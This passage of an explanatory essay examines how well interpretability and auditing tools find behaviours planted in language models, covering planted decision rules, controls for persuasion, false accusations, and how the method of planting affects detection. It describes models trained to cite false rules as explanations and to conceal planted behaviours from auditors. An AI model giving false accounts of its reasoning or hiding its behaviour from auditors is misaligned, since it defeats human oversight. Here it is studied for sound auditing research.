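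The scoring hides some of this damage because it doesn't penalize wrong guesses. If each of ten guesses had an independent 5% chance of being right, about 40% of runs would count as successes. The comparison between tools is fair in the sense that every run has ten guesses, but a tool that makes the guesses more varied can score as well as one that makes the agent's best guess more accurate.

### A planted rule

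In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted an exact rule in each model. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small model, to answer yes or no from ten labelled facts, for example about a car somebody might buy. Each copy learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

They also trained a third of the models to give the true rule as the reason for their decisions, and another third to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. The remaining third were not trained to explain their decisions. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted the model's decisions on other cases.

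| What the agent had besides ten decisions | Models with no explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

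Gradients and relevance patching were the only tools that helped consistently. Gradients measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. When the models' descriptions of themselves were accurate, however, asking the models worked best.

The gains are small, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. Knowing what kind of rule to look for also helped almost as much as the best tool, relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues tested a simple program that had no access to the model's internals but assumed that the rule was a small decision tree. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%, nearly as well as relevance patching on the models with false explanations.

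Relevance patching was better at showing which facts mattered than at showing how they mattered. For models without explanations, it raised the agent's score from 61.6% to 78.4% on a measure of whether the agent named the right facts and only those. The agent still often got thresholds wrong, such as how much horsepower a car needed.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the decisions the agent has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. For a perfect reasoner, the gain in accuracy from adding W satisfies

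0 ≤ gain ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the conditional mutual information, or how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. A gain of 5 points requires at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats. If the tool's output only repeats what the decisions and the explanation already reveal, I is zero and so is the gain.

A perfect reasoner never does worse with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. So when an agent's success rate falls from 35.5% to 22.3% after it receives a tool, the loss must come from how the agent reacts to the tool's output.

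A planted rule determines what the model answers but not which units produce the answer. On a smaller scale, researchers can also choose the units. An engineer could set the weights of a husky classifier by hand so that unit 40 detects snow and unit 12 has no connection to the output. Any interpretation that credited unit 12 with the answer would then be false. Korznikov and colleagues did something close to this when they built artificial activations from known directions. Most of the autoencoder designs they tested missed nearly all of those directions.

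### Controls for persuasion

A tool can help investigators succeed more often without giving them any information about the model. It might hold their attention, suggest things to try or lead them to flag more models. Four controls help to separate these effects from the effect of real information.

The basic control is a group that investigates the same models for the same length of time without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues make this comparison for every tool, measuring how much it improves on a predictor without it.

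A second group of investigators should receive the tool's output for a different model, without being told. If they improve as much as those with the real output, the improvement didn't come from information about the model being studied. In a related check, Szablewski and colleagues scored the output for a model with one planted behaviour against a different behaviour, which showed how high a score could be by accident. One can also withhold the activations from the describing model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions of activations contained nothing that the describing model couldn't have got from the input text.

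Some of the models should have nothing planted in them, so that the test can measure false alarms. AuditBench can't measure these, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Anthropic included models with nothing planted when it tested an agent that designs tests for a given behaviour. In 88% of runs, the agent's test distinguished the models with the behaviour from those without it.

Finally, researchers should count confident wrong conclusions separately from admissions of failure. Zhong and colleagues did something similar for the models that cited false rules. Agents that read those models' explanations named facts from the false rule 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The agents' accuracy also fell from 75.0% to 73.1%, but that drop is within the margin of error, so the named facts are clearer evidence that the explanations misled them.

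Here is an example with invented numbers. Three groups each investigate 100 models with a planted behaviour and 100 clean ones.

| Group | Right behaviour named (of 100) | Wrong behaviour named (of 100) | Clean models accused (of 100) | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Tool output from another model | 35 | 30 | 45 | 35 of 110 (32%) |
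| Tool output from the right model | 50 | 30 | 45 | 50 of 125 (40%) |

The tool raises success from 30% to 50%, but an accusation made with it is less likely to be right than one made without it. A study that reported only the first column would not show this second result. Of the 20 extra correct findings, 5 also appear when the output comes from another model, so about 15 depend on information about the model being investigated. All 55 extra mistakes also appear with the other model's output. The tool does contain information, but investigators are too ready to believe its output.

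False accusations matter more outside the laboratory, where most models may have no hidden behaviour. If only 50 of 1,000 models had one, investigators without the tool would make about 115 accusations, of which 15 (13%) would be right. With the tool they would make about 468, of which 25 (5%) would be right, and someone would have to check the rest. Anthropic describes a mild version of this problem with another of its agents, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviours but produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

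### How the behaviour got there

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant them by training an already trained model on a small set of examples about one subject, which can leave an unusually clear trace in the activations.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They planted each by seven methods in models with about a billion weights, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They also had a language model guess the behaviour from samples of the models' ordinary output. It almost always failed, and they excluded from the main results a group of models where it did better,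 so reading the outputs can't explain much of what the tools found.

Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led an investigator to the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in models trained on the original examples. The figure was 16.3% for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating the responses of one of those models. This is possibly because the original examples were unnatural in style and left a trace of it, whereas the imitators saw only ordinary-looking responses.

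In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the behaviour into the data for one stage of the model's original training, which usually made it harder to find. But the ranking of the other methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model, so researchers can't simply correct the results from the easier models. Most of the tools also worked best when investigators could compare the model with a version from before the behaviour was planted, and investigators of real models often don't have one.

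An auditor's success may also come from what a model writes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical use. The more often a model's outputs stated its bias, the more often an auditor with access only to those outputs found it (correlation 0.79). Tools that use the model's internals helped with all the race biases, but steering reduced success on the age biases.

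Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failure to find a planted behaviour is still informative, because a tool that can't find a simple rule in a small model is unlikely to find something subtler in a large one. This seems mostly right, though training a model not to confess to a planted behaviour may make that behaviour harder to find than a natural one. Success is harder to extend to other models, and Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether improvements measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

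Researchers can occasionally check an interpretation afterwards even when nobody planted the answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language, often before anything in the prompt plausibly indicated this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, and later found such examples.

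That check was possible because the training data contained a record of the cause. Šekrst and Geld point out that for hidden objectives and deliberate deception, researchers know the true answer only when they have planted it, and a model in ordinary use has no planted answer.
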